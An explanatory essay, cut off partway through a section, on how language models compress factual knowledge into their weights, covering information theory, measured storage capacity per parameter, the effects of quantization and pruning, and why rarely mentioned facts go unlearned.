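# How Language Models Compress World Facts into Their Weights, and What This Does to Niche Questions

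## Facts, weights and lossy compression

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one, appends it and repeats the process. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and people use them to look up facts such as who composed an opera, when a bridge opened or where a minor footballer was born. The answers are mostly right on well-known subjects but wrong much more often on obscure ones, and the wrong answers tend to have the same tone as the right ones.

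Unless someone connects a language model to a search engine or pastes documents into the conversation, it has only its weights to draw on. The weights, also called parameters, are numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. Researchers call an answer that comes from the weights alone *closed-book*, as in an exam. A *fact* here means a link between an entity, an attribute and a value, such as a particular bridge, its opening year and 1931. The weights contain no table of such links, and whatever they hold about the bridge is a by-product of training on text.

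### How text becomes weights

Training starts with random weights and a very large collection of text. Software cuts the text into tokens, feeds the model a stretch of them and compares the model's probabilities for the next token with the token that came next. Suppose a passage ends "the bridge opened in 1931", and the model, given the words before the year, assigns 1931 a probability of one in a thousand. The software calculates which direction of change in each weight would raise that probability, then moves each weight slightly in that direction. This step leaves only small changes in the weights, not a copy of the sentence, and the model uses those same weights for every other sentence.

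In practice, each update combines many passages. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the Chinese company DeepSeek's latest model series, the larger of the two models was trained on 33 trillion tokens in batches of up to 94.4 million. That works out to roughly 350,000 updates. A sentence that occurs once in the training data directly affects one of them, where its influence is combined with that of some 94 million other tokens.

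The trained model answers a closed-book question by continuing it as a passage of text. If the weights make 1931 the likely continuation of a question about the bridge, the model recalls the fact.

### Bits and prediction

How much room does a fact take up? Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. Suppose a bridge opened in some year between 1001 and 2024, and every year is equally likely. That makes 1,024 possibilities. Each yes-or-no question that halves the range supplies one bit, and ten halvings leave a single year, because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. So the year takes 10 bits. When some values are likelier than others, the average cost is the *entropy*,

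$$H = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x),$$

which comes to 10 bits for 1,024 equally likely years and to less as soon as the odds are uneven. Someone who learns that the bridge is a steel suspension bridge might be down to 128 plausible years, or 7 bits. General knowledge about bridges has then supplied 3 of the 10 bits. The other 7 belong to this bridge, and a model that is to name the year reliably needs them from somewhere.

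The same arithmetic ties prediction to compression. Claude Shannon's source coding theorem of 1948 implies that a token to which a model gives probability *p* can take up −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits. A token with probability 1/2 costs one bit, a token with probability 1/1,024 costs ten, and a near-certain token at 0.99 costs about a seventieth of a bit. The costs of a whole passage add up, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) sets out, to

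$$L = -\log_2 p_1 - \log_2 p_2 - \cdots - \log_2 p_n,$$

where *p<sub>j</sub>* is the probability that the model gave to the *j*-th token after reading all the tokens before it.

A technique called arithmetic coding comes very close to this total. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the string "AIXI". The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and gives each possible first letter a slice as wide as its probability, so "A", with probability 0.45, gets the slice from 0 to 0.45. It then divides that slice among the possible second letters in the same way, so "I", with probability 0.6, gets the part from 0.09 to 0.36, and it repeats this for each remaining letter. The more probable the text, the wider the final slice. Any number inside the final slice identifies the message, and the coder can write one down in about −log<sub>2</sub>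 of the slice's width in bits, which is within two bits of the sum above. A decoder running the same model rebuilds the same slices and recovers the text exactly.

Next-token training reduces that same sum, up to a constant factor. Improving prediction is therefore the same as shortening the code, and Delétang and colleagues conclude that developers already train language models for maximum compression. *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (2026) traces the compression technique back to neural-network compressors that Schmidhuber and Heil built in 1996.

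### Lossless with a coder, lossy without one

People who say that language models compress text may mean either of two things, and it's easy to slide from one to the other.

A language model together with a coder can compress a text and restore it without loss. Delétang and colleagues tested this on the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia. Using probabilities from Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, the coder reduced the file to 8.3% of its size. The gzip utility reduced it to 32.3%, even though gzip could process the file whole while Chinchilla received it in pieces of 2,048 bytes. Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, which may have improved its result. On random bytes, which are unpredictable, Chinchilla's output was slightly larger than the input, at 100.8% of its size.

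The 8.3% excludes the size of the model, though. At two bytes per weight, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, and including them raises the figure for this one-gigabyte file to 14,008%. Delétang and colleagues estimate that a large model saves more space than it takes up only when it compresses terabytes of data.

The other claim concerns *the weights alone*. In the Wikipedia experiment, the decoder needs the coder's string of bits as well as Chinchilla's weights, so no one can recover the file from the weights alone. *Towards Optimal Learning of Language Models* (2024) describes an algorithm that shows the separate roles of the bits and the model when the stored text is the training text itself. The encoder uses an untrained model to code the first batch of text, trains the model on that batch, codes the second batch with the updated model, and so on. The decoder starts with the same untrained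 model and the coded batches. It decodes the first batch, then trains on it exactly as the encoder did, which gives it the model it needs to decode the second. By the end, it has the complete training text and the finished weights.

Chinchilla reconstructed Wikipedia perfectly by decoding a string of bits that carried the text. A company that releases a model ships only the weights, which have lost most of the exact wording. The weights are a *lossy compression* of the training text because they take less space than exact reconstruction would need, so nobody can recover all of the text from them. A model answers closed-book questions from its weights, so Chinchilla's perfect reconstruction is no evidence that it can recite Wikipedia.

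### Bytes of text, bytes of weights

*DeepSeek-V4* reports 1.6 trillion parameters and 33 trillion training tokens for V4-Pro, the larger DeepSeek model, which is enough to estimate how its training text compares in size with its weights. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) puts the tokenizer of DeepSeek's earlier R1 model, which V4 keeps almost unchanged, at 4.70 bytes per token on English web text. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) gives 4.99 for English, 3.25 for code and 2.85 for mathematics. The training text therefore came to somewhere between 94 and 165 terabytes, depending on the mix, or about 155 if it were all English web text. DeepSeek's model card lists the base model's weights in a mostly 8-bit format, close to one byte each, so they take up about 1.6 terabytes, and the text is roughly 60 to 100 times as large.

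That ratio overstates the loss, because text contains a lot of redundancy that any decent compressor removes. But even if the whole collection could be compressed to Chinchilla's 8.3%, the 155 terabytes would shrink only to about 13, still eight times the size of the weights. The weights have room for about 0.4 bits per token, while text compressed at Chinchilla's rate needs about 3. This calculation is rough. The gap would be smaller with a newer model, which would predict text better than Chinchilla, and because web pages repeat one another a good deal. It would be larger if the calculation used measured storage, which is well below the eight bits that each weight occupies.

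DeepSeek also trained a smaller model, V4-Flash, which has less than a fifth of the parameters, on almost the same amount of text (32 trillion tokens). The scores below are percentages for the base models, before any training as assistants. SimpleQA Verified and FACTS Parametric consist of short factual questions. BIG-Bench Hard and DROP mainly test reasoning and reading, and MATH consists of competition math problems.

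| | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| SimpleQA Verified | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 |
| FACTS Parametric | 27.1 | 33.9 | 62.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 87.6 | 86.9 | 87.5 |
| DROP | 88.2 | 88.6 | 88.7 |
| MATH | 60.5 | 57.4 | 64.5 |

From Flash to Pro, fact recall nearly doubles, while reasoning and reading scores barely change and mathematics scores rise by seven points. This is roughly what we would expect if a few hundred billion weights are enough for general skills but storing more facts requires more weights. DeepSeek's researchers attribute Flash's weaker knowledge to its smaller size. Size may not explain the whole difference, though, because Pro also does more computation per token. Data and training method matter too, since the older V3.2 has more than twice as many parameters as Flash but scores lower on both fact tests.

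### Where in the weights facts sit

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text. Feed-forward layers then process each position on its own, and interpretability researchers often describe these as key-value memories. In simplified form, a feed-forward layer receives a vector *x* that represents the text up to this point, and computes

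$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i .$$

Each key *k<sub>i</sub>* is a row of weights that matches certain patterns in the text. The function *f* lets strong matches through and damps weak ones. Each value *v<sub>i</sub>* is another row of weights, and adding it to the output makes some next tokens more likely. At the end of "the Such-and-such Bridge opened in", keys that match the bridge's name and keys that match opening dates would produce strong signals, and the sum of their values would favour 1931. Unlike a database entry, each key-value pair serves many facts, and each fact usually draws on many pairs across several layers, so changing a pair to suit one fact disturbs others.

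In V4-Pro these feed-forward layers hold about 97% of the weights. Each of the model's 61 layers contains 385 feed-forward blocks, called experts, and each expert has 3,072 key-value pairs, for a total of about 72 million pairs. (DeepSeek's variant gives each pair two keys instead of one.) The model uses only seven experts per layer for any one token.

### From a blurry JPEG to a measurement

In February 2023, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang published "ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web" in *The New Yorker*. JPEG is the common photo format that saves space by dropping fine detail. In the programmer Simon Willison's (2023) summary of the article, ChatGPT is a very lossy compression of a vast amount of information, and it fills the gaps with grammatically correct interpolation. An image viewer estimates missing detail from what the file has kept. Likewise, a language model without the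 bridge's opening year can produce one from what is typical of similar bridges.

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, set out to measure what Chiang had offered as a comparison. They start from the principle that a good lossy compressor keeps only what serves its purpose. For a language model the purpose is predicting the text to come (*Y*) from the text so far (*X*), and in between lie the model's internal activations (*Z*), the numbers it computes as it processes a passage. Mutual information, written *I*, is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Their score is

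$$\text{optimality} = \frac{I(Y;Z)}{I(X;Z)},$$

which approaches 1 when nearly everything the activations retain about the input bears on what comes next.

Conklin and colleagues ran 10,000 samples of web text through versions of OLMo2, an open family of models, saved at successive points in training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, information about the coming text rose first. Then, as the prediction error levelled off, information about the input began to fall, and this second phase took up most of the training run. The 32-billion model followed the same course. The 1-billion model completed the first phase but then wavered and drifted away from optimal compression, and the researchers suggest that a model may need to be a certain minimum size to compress data of a given complexity well. Across 47 open-weight models, how close a model came to optimal compression correlated with its average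 score on six benchmarks (*r* = 0.52), while information about the coming text on its own did not (*r* = 0.08).

This is decent evidence that training discards information selectively, which had been disputed. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work on simpler networks found that the discarding phase could depend on a technical choice in the network's design, and that networks could generalise without it. But the study measures activations, not weights, and relates them to stretches of at most four tokens. It can't show how many facts a model retains, or which ones.

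Conklin's companion essay, *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, has a table of what each format loses. MP3 discards frequencies outside human hearing, JPEG discards subtle colour variations, and the entry for language models is a question mark. Conklin also proposes asking whether the compression preserved the right structure instead of whether the model memorised a given fact. That seems right for explaining how models handle prompts that weren't in their training data. But for someone who wants to know when a particular bridge opened, what matters is still whether the model memorised the date.

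The image comparison breaks down because a wrong date shows no sign of the loss. In an overcompressed JPEG, edges smear and blocks appear in the sky, so the viewer knows not to trust the small print on a distant sign. Suppose the weights have narrowed the bridge's opening to the 1930s, with all ten years equally likely, so that about 3.3 bits are missing. The model holds that uncertainty as a spread of probabilities. An image can blend ten candidate shades into one dull patch, but years can't be blended, so a model that writes a specific year has to pick one. It could instead write "in the 1930s" or say that it isn't sure. If it writes 1934 and the bridge opened in 1931, the wrong year looks as precise to the reader as the right one would have.

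## How much factual information the weights can hold

Researchers can't easily measure how much factual information a commercial model has stored, because nobody knows how many facts its training text contained or how many bits they add up to. They therefore train small models on data whose information content they can calculate, usually data they generated themselves.

### Invented people

The most widely used figure comes from Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*. They wrote a program that generates biographies of fictional people. For each person, it picks a name, gender, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random from fixed lists, and adds a workplace determined by the employer. It then writes a six-sentence biography in which, for example, Anya Briar Forger is born on October 2, 1996, grows up in Princeton and studies communications. The program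 has 50 templates for each sentence and shuffles the sentences every time, so the model is trained on the same facts in different wording.

The random draws make the bits countable. There are 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors, 263 employers and two genders, so one person's attributes take

$$\log_2(67{,}200 \times 200 \times 300 \times 100 \times 263 \times 2) \approx 47.6 \text{ bits}.$$

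General knowledge can't reduce this, since nothing about Forger's name makes Princeton more likely than any other city on the list. Which names occur is also information, amounting to 4 bits per person when the program picks 10 million names from 160 million possible ones.

To see how much of this a trained model has stored, Allen-Zhu and Li look at the probability it gives to the right value. After Forger's name and the words "was born on", a probability of *p* for the correct date leaves −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits missing. If the model finds all 67,200 dates equally likely, it has stored none of the 16 bits. If it has narrowed the date down to two equally likely candidates, it has stored 15. The count covers only the tokens that carry a fact, because being good at predicting stock phrases is not knowledge about anybody. For *N* people and a model with *P* parameters, the bits stored per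 parameter are

$$R = \frac{N(\log_2 N_0 - \ell_{\text{name}}) + N(47.6 - \ell_{\text{value}})}{P},$$

where *N*<sub>0</sub> is the 160 million possible names and each *ℓ* is the average number of bits that the model would still need. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, small terms aside, no model could do this well on random data with fewer bits in its weights than the top line of the formula. So the count is a lower bound on what the weights contain.

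Researchers trained versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with between 1 million and 500 million parameters, on biographies of 10,000 to 10 million people. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter whatever the size of the data set, and no model stored more than 2.3. The models' depth and width made no difference, and using Llama 2 to write more natural biographies lowered the amount stored only slightly. After further training on questions about half the people, the models could answer questions about the other half, and only models filled to the limit lost some accuracy.

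When Allen-Zhu and Li removed all the feed-forward layers from a model, it still stored about 2 bits per parameter, so attention layers can evidently hold facts too. With less training, though, the capacity of the model without feed-forward layers was lower than that of the full model by a factor of more than 1.5.

The 2-bit figure depends heavily on repetition. With 100 exposures per fact instead of 1,000, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. An exposure is one statement of the fact in any wording, so a model can get many in one pass through a large collection of text. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a model might see the capital of the United States stated 1,000 times in one pass through Wikipedia, and a million times in one pass through Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. It might see a minor bridge's opening year only a handful of times.

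### Precision, experts and junk text

Allen-Zhu and Li rounded the models' 16-bit weights to 8 bits after training, a step called *quantization*, and the models lost almost no capacity, even those already storing 2 bits of facts per parameter. Two bits out of 8 is a quarter of the theoretical maximum, which seems dense for weights learned by gradient descent. Rounding to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. The 4-bit models also held less per gigabyte, since facts filled about 17% of the space instead of 25%. However, Allen-Zhu and Li tried only one rounding package, and they suggest that good 4-bit models may need the rounding built into training.

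A model like V4-Pro leaves most of its experts idle for each token, so we also need to know whether the idle experts add to its capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li replaced each feed-forward layer with 32 small experts and let each token use one. These models used 8.8% of their parameters for each token, but their capacity per parameter was only 1.3 times lower than that of ordinary models at 1,000 exposures, and 1.5 times lower at 100. So the total number of parameters is roughly the right number for estimating how many facts a model can store, at least up to 32 experts.

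Low-quality text reduced capacity far more. In this experiment, one token in eight came from the biographies being tested, and the rest came from biographies of 100 million other people, each of which appeared less than once on average. The model still saw each tested fact 100 times, but its capacity for those facts fell by a factor of 20, to around 0.05 bits per parameter. Even with 1,000 exposures, capacity was still 1.3 times lower than with 100 exposures and no junk. Filler about only 1,000 people, repeated over and over, did no harm. The damage therefore came from the many new facts that never recurred rather than from the filler's share of tokens. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the non-repeating filler to the serial numbers of random products on web pages.

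Allen-Zhu and Li reduced the capacity lost to junk data by putting one special token in front of every useful biography, much as a developer might put "wikipedia.org" in front of every Wikipedia paragraph. At 100 exposures, the loss shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, and at 300 exposures the models matched the result for 100 exposures without junk. The researchers gave no other sign that the token marked useful text. I wouldn't expect the factor of 20 to hold for real web pages, which are less extreme than millions of unrelated random facts, but the direction of the effect is probably the same.

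### Random strings

A higher figure, 3.6 bits per parameter, is also widely cited. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) obtained it in *How much do language models memorize?* using text that contains no facts. They wanted to separate memorization from generalization, since a model that correctly completes a sum may have calculated the answer instead of memorizing it. They made strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carries 11 bits and each string 704, and a model can't infer any token from the others.

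Morris and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on larger and larger sets of these strings. They calculated how much each model stored by taking the set's total information and subtracting the bits still needed to encode the set using the trained model. The models memorized small sets completely. On larger sets the number of stored bits stopped rising, and the researchers took this maximum as the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored at most 25.1 million bits, enough for about 36,000 strings. The models averaged 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit training and 3.83 with 32-bit training, so doubling the memory per parameter increased capacity by only 9%.

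Morris and colleagues call their figure slightly larger than Allen-Zhu and Li's, which they describe, not quite correctly, as an estimate via quantization. Allen-Zhu and Li computed their 2 bits from 16-bit models and quantized afterwards. More importantly, the two figures measure different things. Morris and colleagues count everything a model retains about strings that it only has to continue in one fixed form. Allen-Zhu and Li count only the facts, although their models must also use weights to learn the sentence templates and to connect a name to a birth date in any wording. Answering closed-book questions requires this extra learning too, so the lower figure is the better guide here.

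Training length may explain some of the gap. Over a million steps of 2,048 strings each, a model at its capacity limit would train on every string more than 50,000 times.

Even the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is a ceiling, measured on random strings that offer nothing to generalize from. When Morris and colleagues used ordinary web text instead, models memorized specific passages until their capacity was full. On larger data sets, they retained less about individual passages and relied more on general patterns. The number of bits per parameter also depends on the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the same approach to random labels and found 0.78 bits per parameter. Across these set-ups, capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

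### Counting whole facts

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, measured how many real facts a model can memorize. Their main data came from a commercial table of 10 million companies, with fields such as founding date, legal representative and longitude. They trained models to produce the correct value when given a company and a field, and defined capacity as the largest number of facts at which a model could still reproduce 95% of them exactly.

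Capacity rose linearly with model size when the number of passes through the data was held fixed. A line fitted to models of up to 38 million parameters correctly predicted the capacity of a model eight times larger. More passes increased capacity up to about 1,000 passes, close to the number of exposures that Allen-Zhu and Li needed. With fewer than about 35 passes, the models could hardly memorize any set of facts to the 95% standard.

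Lu and colleagues then repeated the size experiment on Wikidata, a free database of facts linked to Wikipedia. They estimated that storing all of its roughly 15 billion facts would take a model with about 1,000 billion parameters, or some 67 per fact, and 100 training passes. They extrapolated this from models with at most half a billion parameters, so the estimate is accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

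Some facts also take up space twice. Lu and colleagues found that learning the same facts in both directions, such as who represents a company and which company that person represents, was as hard as learning two unrelated sets, even though a model could in principle infer one direction from the other. Facts that follow from others, such as the difference between two companies' longitudes, also took up separate space. Closely related fields, such as a company's type and its type code, did share space.

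An October 2026 study appears at first to overturn the straight line. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, searched for the smallest model that memorizes a set of random facts without a single error. Each fact links one entity to another through one of three relations, and each entity has its own token. For every data set, from 45 facts to 49,920, they narrowed down the smallest workable *width*, the length of the vectors inside a one-layer transformer. They tuned the training settings far more thoroughly than earlier studies had, and allowed up to 40,000 exposures per fact. The smallest width *d* followed

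$$d = 2.756\,\ln(N + 80.6) - 10.09,$$

where *N* is the number of facts. So about 1,100 times as many facts required only about six times the width. The parameters in the transformer's layers grow with the square of the width, so on this count a few thousand parameters suffice for 50,000 facts. Basareh and colleagues conclude that language models may have substantially more room for knowledge than earlier estimates indicate.

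That conclusion looks too strong to me, because the count leaves out the embedding table, which gives every token its own row of *d* weights. At 49,920 facts there are 16,640 entities, so each fact takes log<sub>2</sub> 16,640, or about 14 bits, and the whole set takes 700,000 bits. The layers contain 4,617 weights, which could hold only 148,000 bits even at 32 bits each. Most of the facts must therefore be in the embedding table, which at that size contains 99% of all the weights. Basareh and colleagues also report a count that includes every parameter. It gives 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for the six largest data sets, and the figure seems to level off there. Allen-Zhu and Li got almost exactly the same result from a different task and much longer training. Large models also have a fixed vocabulary and spell most names with several tokens, so a new footballer doesn't add a row of weights.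 Basareh and colleagues did not test whether their logarithmic law holds under that condition.

Their tuning experiments cast doubt on part of Lu and colleagues' work. When Basareh and colleagues adjusted only the learning rate and batch size, data with two-way relations, such as siblings, needed as large a model as random data. With full tuning, it needed a smaller one. Models may therefore store a fact separately in each direction partly because of how researchers trained them, though sibling relations are simpler than those between companies and their representatives.

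### What shrinking a model does to its facts

People who run models on cheaper hardware often shrink the finished weights by quantizing them or by *pruning* them, which means removing some of the weights or setting them to zero. The evidence only partly supports the idea that shrinking destroys facts before general skills. We might expect this because DeepSeek's two model sizes suggested that facts need more weights than general skills do.

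Storing weights at 8 bits each usually preserves the information they hold. *Bits and Memories* (2026) measured how well quantized models reproduce passages from their training text and found almost no loss at 8 bits. At 4 bits, a model with 410 million parameters lost nearly three quarters of its memorized passages but just under half of its general capability. Full-precision weights reproduced an average of about 28 of 32 tokens before the first error, while 4-bit weights reproduced about 12. However, reciting a passage is a harder test than giving a date, because one wrong token ends the match.

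*When Reasoning Meets Compression* (Zhang, Kwek and colleagues, 2025) compared factual recall with reasoning in smaller models derived from DeepSeek's R1. The scores below, in percent, are for the 70-billion-parameter version. MuSiQue questions require combining several facts, and here the model answered them closed-book, without reference texts. AIME is a mathematics competition, and FOLIO and Temporal Sequences test logical reasoning about information given in the prompt.

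| | Original | 4-bit | 3-bit | Half the weights pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 13.3 | 10.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 46.7 | 23.3 |
| FOLIO | 79.8 | 77.0 | 71.8 | 71.6 |
| Temporal Sequences | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 97.6 |

The 4-bit and 3-bit columns use GPTQ, a common quantization method, and the last column uses a pruning method called SparseGPT. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the number of weights matters more for knowledge than for reasoning. Scores on the two logic tests fit this conclusion because they barely fall, but pruning cut the competition mathematics score by nearly two thirds and the MuSiQue score by only half. MuSiQue also requires some reasoning, so a lower score there isn't purely a loss of facts.

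von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, reach the opposite conclusion, that compression largely preserves factual knowledge while reasoning degrades. When they pruned half the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with a method called Wanda, it kept 84% of its knowledge score and only 40% of its reasoning score. But their knowledge tests are multiple choice. On MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 40.6%, and guessing alone would give 25%. Measured above that baseline, the model kept 43% of its MMLU score, hardly more than it kept of its reasoning. Picking one of four answers also takes at most 2 bits, whereas naming a year out of 128 takes 7. A weakened trace of a fact may be enough for the exam and not for the open question.

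Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025) probably make the fairest comparison so far of how quantization affects recall and reasoning, in *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models*. They used open questions for recall, subtracted the guessing rate from every multiple-choice score, and fitted one formula to hundreds of quantized versions of Qwen3 and Llama 3 models. In the Qwen3 models, reasoning was more sensitive than recall to the number of bits. By their formula, going from 4 bits to 3 would lower a 50% score to about 42% for recall and 39% for reasoning. In the Llama 3 models, recall and reasoning were nearly equally sensitive. Recall depended more than other uses of knowledge on how much sample text the quantization method had for adjusting its rounding. Zhou and colleagues suggest that exact recall needs precisely aligned signals, while small rounding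 errors in reasoning add up over many steps.

At 2 bits, the performance of models with fewer than 2 billion parameters collapsed on every task. Models with at least 4 billion kept some recall when Zhou and colleagues chose the settings carefully, but lost their ability to reason. With less favourable settings, models lose recall too. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) reports that 2-bit versions of Llama 3.1 8B and similar models completely failed a simple test of factual recall.

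Some skills survive pruning better than factual recall does. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2023) found that models could still learn a simple rule from examples in the prompt after losing 60% to 70% of their weights, long after their recall of facts had declined. In *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* (2025), heavy pruning of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model cut its MMLU score from 56% to 26%, about the level of guessing, and its school mathematics score from 27% to 2%. Its instruction-following score rose slightly, from 9% to 13%. A shrunken model can therefore still write fluently and follow instructions after losing much of its factual knowledge, and a user who tries it on everyday tasks may not notice the loss.

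### From parameters to facts

The measured rates give a rough estimate of how many facts real models can hold. A fact that picks out one of about a million possible values, such as a town, takes about 20 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model holds 14 billion bits, or about 700 million such facts. The table repeats the calculation at Allen-Zhu and Li's other rates and for a model with 1 trillion parameters.

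| Conditions | Bits per parameter | Facts in 7 billion parameters | Facts in 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures | 2 | 700 million | 100 billion |
| 100 exposures | 1 | 350 million | 50 billion |
| 100 exposures, seven eighths junk | 0.05 | 17.5 million | 2.5 billion |

Lu and colleagues' rate of 67 parameters per Wikidata fact gives about 105 million facts for a model with 7 billion parameters and 15 billion facts for one with a trillion, both within the table's range. The estimates in the right-hand column are less certain because a trillion parameters is 2,000 times the size of the largest model in Allen-Zhu and Li's main experiments. A real model must also use some of its weights for grammar, code and dozens of languages.

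Allen-Zhu and Li compare the 14 billion bits that a 7-billion-parameter model can hold with the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks. Wikipedia had 4.5 billion words in early 2024, and they estimate that all English textbooks, without overlaps, contain under 16 billion. They believe, but did not measure, that these 20.5 billion words contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or less than 0.7 bits per word. If so, a well-trained 7-billion-parameter model could hold all of it.

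That estimate could be several times too low without changing the conclusion for the largest models. If Wikipedia is compressed as well as Chinchilla compressed it, a six-byte word takes about 4 bits, which covers the wording as well as the facts. All 20.5 billion words would come to about 82 billion bits, and a trillion parameters at 2 bits each could hold 24 times as much. Yet V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, answers only 55% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified correctly, and models of this size still miss facts that are in Wikipedia. A lack of space for Wikipedia can't fully explain these errors. However, every rate in the table assumes that the model sees a fact at least 100 times in training, and it may see the opening year of a minor bridge only two or three times.

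## Which facts are left out

A trillion-parameter model has room for the facts in Wikipedia many times over, but it still gets some of them wrong. Training lowers the average number of bits the model needs per token across all of the training text. Storing a rare fact barely lowers that average, so the model may not learn it even when it has room.

### What a stored fact saves

Suppose a fact accounts for a share *f* of the tokens in the training text, and a model without it needs *b* extra bits each time it comes up. Storing the fact takes up at least *b* bits of capacity and lowers the average cost per token by *f* × *b*. The saving per bit of capacity is then at most

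$$\frac{f \times b}{b} = f .$$

A fact's value per bit of storage depends only on how often the text mentions it, because the fact's size cancels out. A town that takes 20 bits and a year that takes 7 have the same value per bit if the text mentions them equally often.

Storing a rare fact saves few bits, as some illustrative numbers show. If a bridge's opening year appears three times in V4-Pro's 33 trillion training tokens, and a model that hasn't stored the year needs 7 extra bits to encode it each time, then storing those 7 bits saves 21 bits over the whole training run, or 3 for every bit stored. By comparison, a minor rule of English usage that saves a hundredth of a bit on one token in a thousand would save 330 million bits. Even if the rule takes up 10,000 bits of the weights, that is 33,000 bits saved for every bit stored. Grammar, code syntax and common steps of reasoning all save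 many bits for each bit stored, because they help with an enormous number of passages.

Gradient descent has the same bias in its updates, although it doesn't calculate any of this. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of research on rarely stated knowledge, points out that a fact's expected effect on the weights is proportional to how often the fact occurs.

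### The best use of a fixed capacity

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, formalize this argument by treating the weights and the coder's string of bits as a two-part description of the training text, in which larger weights allow a shorter string. As the weights grow, the best description moves regularities into them in order of how many bits each one saves. Grammar comes first, because it recurs in every sentence, followed by common facts and then rarer ones. Random details, such as a writer's choice between two phrasings, come last. Anything that saves too little to be stored in the weights stays in the string, which a chatbot doesn't have when it answers.

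To derive rates, Pan and colleagues need text with known statistics. In their model each sentence expresses one fact, in wording supplied by a grammar. If fact *k* has come up *N<sub>k</sub>* times in the first *n* − 1 sentences, the next sentence repeats it with probability

$$\frac{N_k - \delta}{n - 1 + \beta},$$

where δ (between 0 and 1) and β are constants, and the remaining probability goes to a fact that hasn't come up before. Common facts therefore keep recurring while new ones never stop arriving. This produces a few very frequent facts and a *long tail*, a very large number of facts that each appear only a few times.

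An ideal learner's avoidable loss per sentence has two parts, one due to grammar and one due to facts. After the learner has read *N* sentences, the grammar part shrinks like 1/*N*, while the facts part shrinks more slowly, like 1/*N*<sup>1−δ</sup>. (Both are upper limits and leave out logarithmic factors.) With δ at 0.5, a hundred times as much text cuts the grammar part by a factor of 100 and the facts part by 10.

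Pan and colleagues then fix the capacity at *C* bits and ask how best to divide it. They leave grammar aside here, since the model learns it so much faster. The fact ranked *i* by frequency occurs with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, proportional to *i*<sup>−1/δ</sup>, and receives *m<sub>i</sub>* bits. The task is to minimise

$$\sum_i p_i\, D_i(m_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i m_i \le C ,$$

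where *D<sub>i</sub>* is the cost that remains after storing *m<sub>i</sub>* bits about the fact, and falls exponentially as *m<sub>i</sub>* grows. At the optimum, the fact ranked *k* contributes a remaining cost proportional to

$$\min\left(k^{-1/\delta},\; C^{-1/\delta}\right).$$

There is a cutoff at a rank proportional to *C*. Every fact ranked above it gets enough bits to reduce its remaining loss to the same low level. For facts below it, the loss stays almost as high as if the model had never seen them.

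Doubling a model's capacity roughly doubles the cutoff rank, which fits the linear relationship that both Allen-Zhu and Li, and Lu and colleagues, measured. But the newly stored facts are rarer than the old ones, so the total loss from missing facts falls slowly. If the frequency of the fact at rank *i* is proportional to *i*<sup>−1.2</sup>, doubling the capacity lowers the remaining loss by only 13%.

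In experiments with invented biographies, Pan and colleagues made some people appear much more often than others, following a power law. Small models learned only the most frequent group, and larger ones gradually added the rest. Small models failed to learn facts below a certain frequency, even after ample training. The theory describes an ideal compressor that already knows the true distribution, so it can't show by itself that gradient descent divides capacity this way. Its agreement with the experiments suggests that real training comes fairly close to the ideal, at least on artificial data.

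### Room to spare and nothing learned

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) come closest to explaining the unused capacity. They mixed biographies of 320,000 invented people into FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of web pages, and trained a model with 70 million parameters on the mixture. When biographies made up 10% to 25% of the text, the model recalled almost none of them. Above 30%, accuracy began to climb. For a model with 410 million parameters and four times as many biographies, accuracy stayed near zero up to a share of 30% and reached 80% at a share of 40%.

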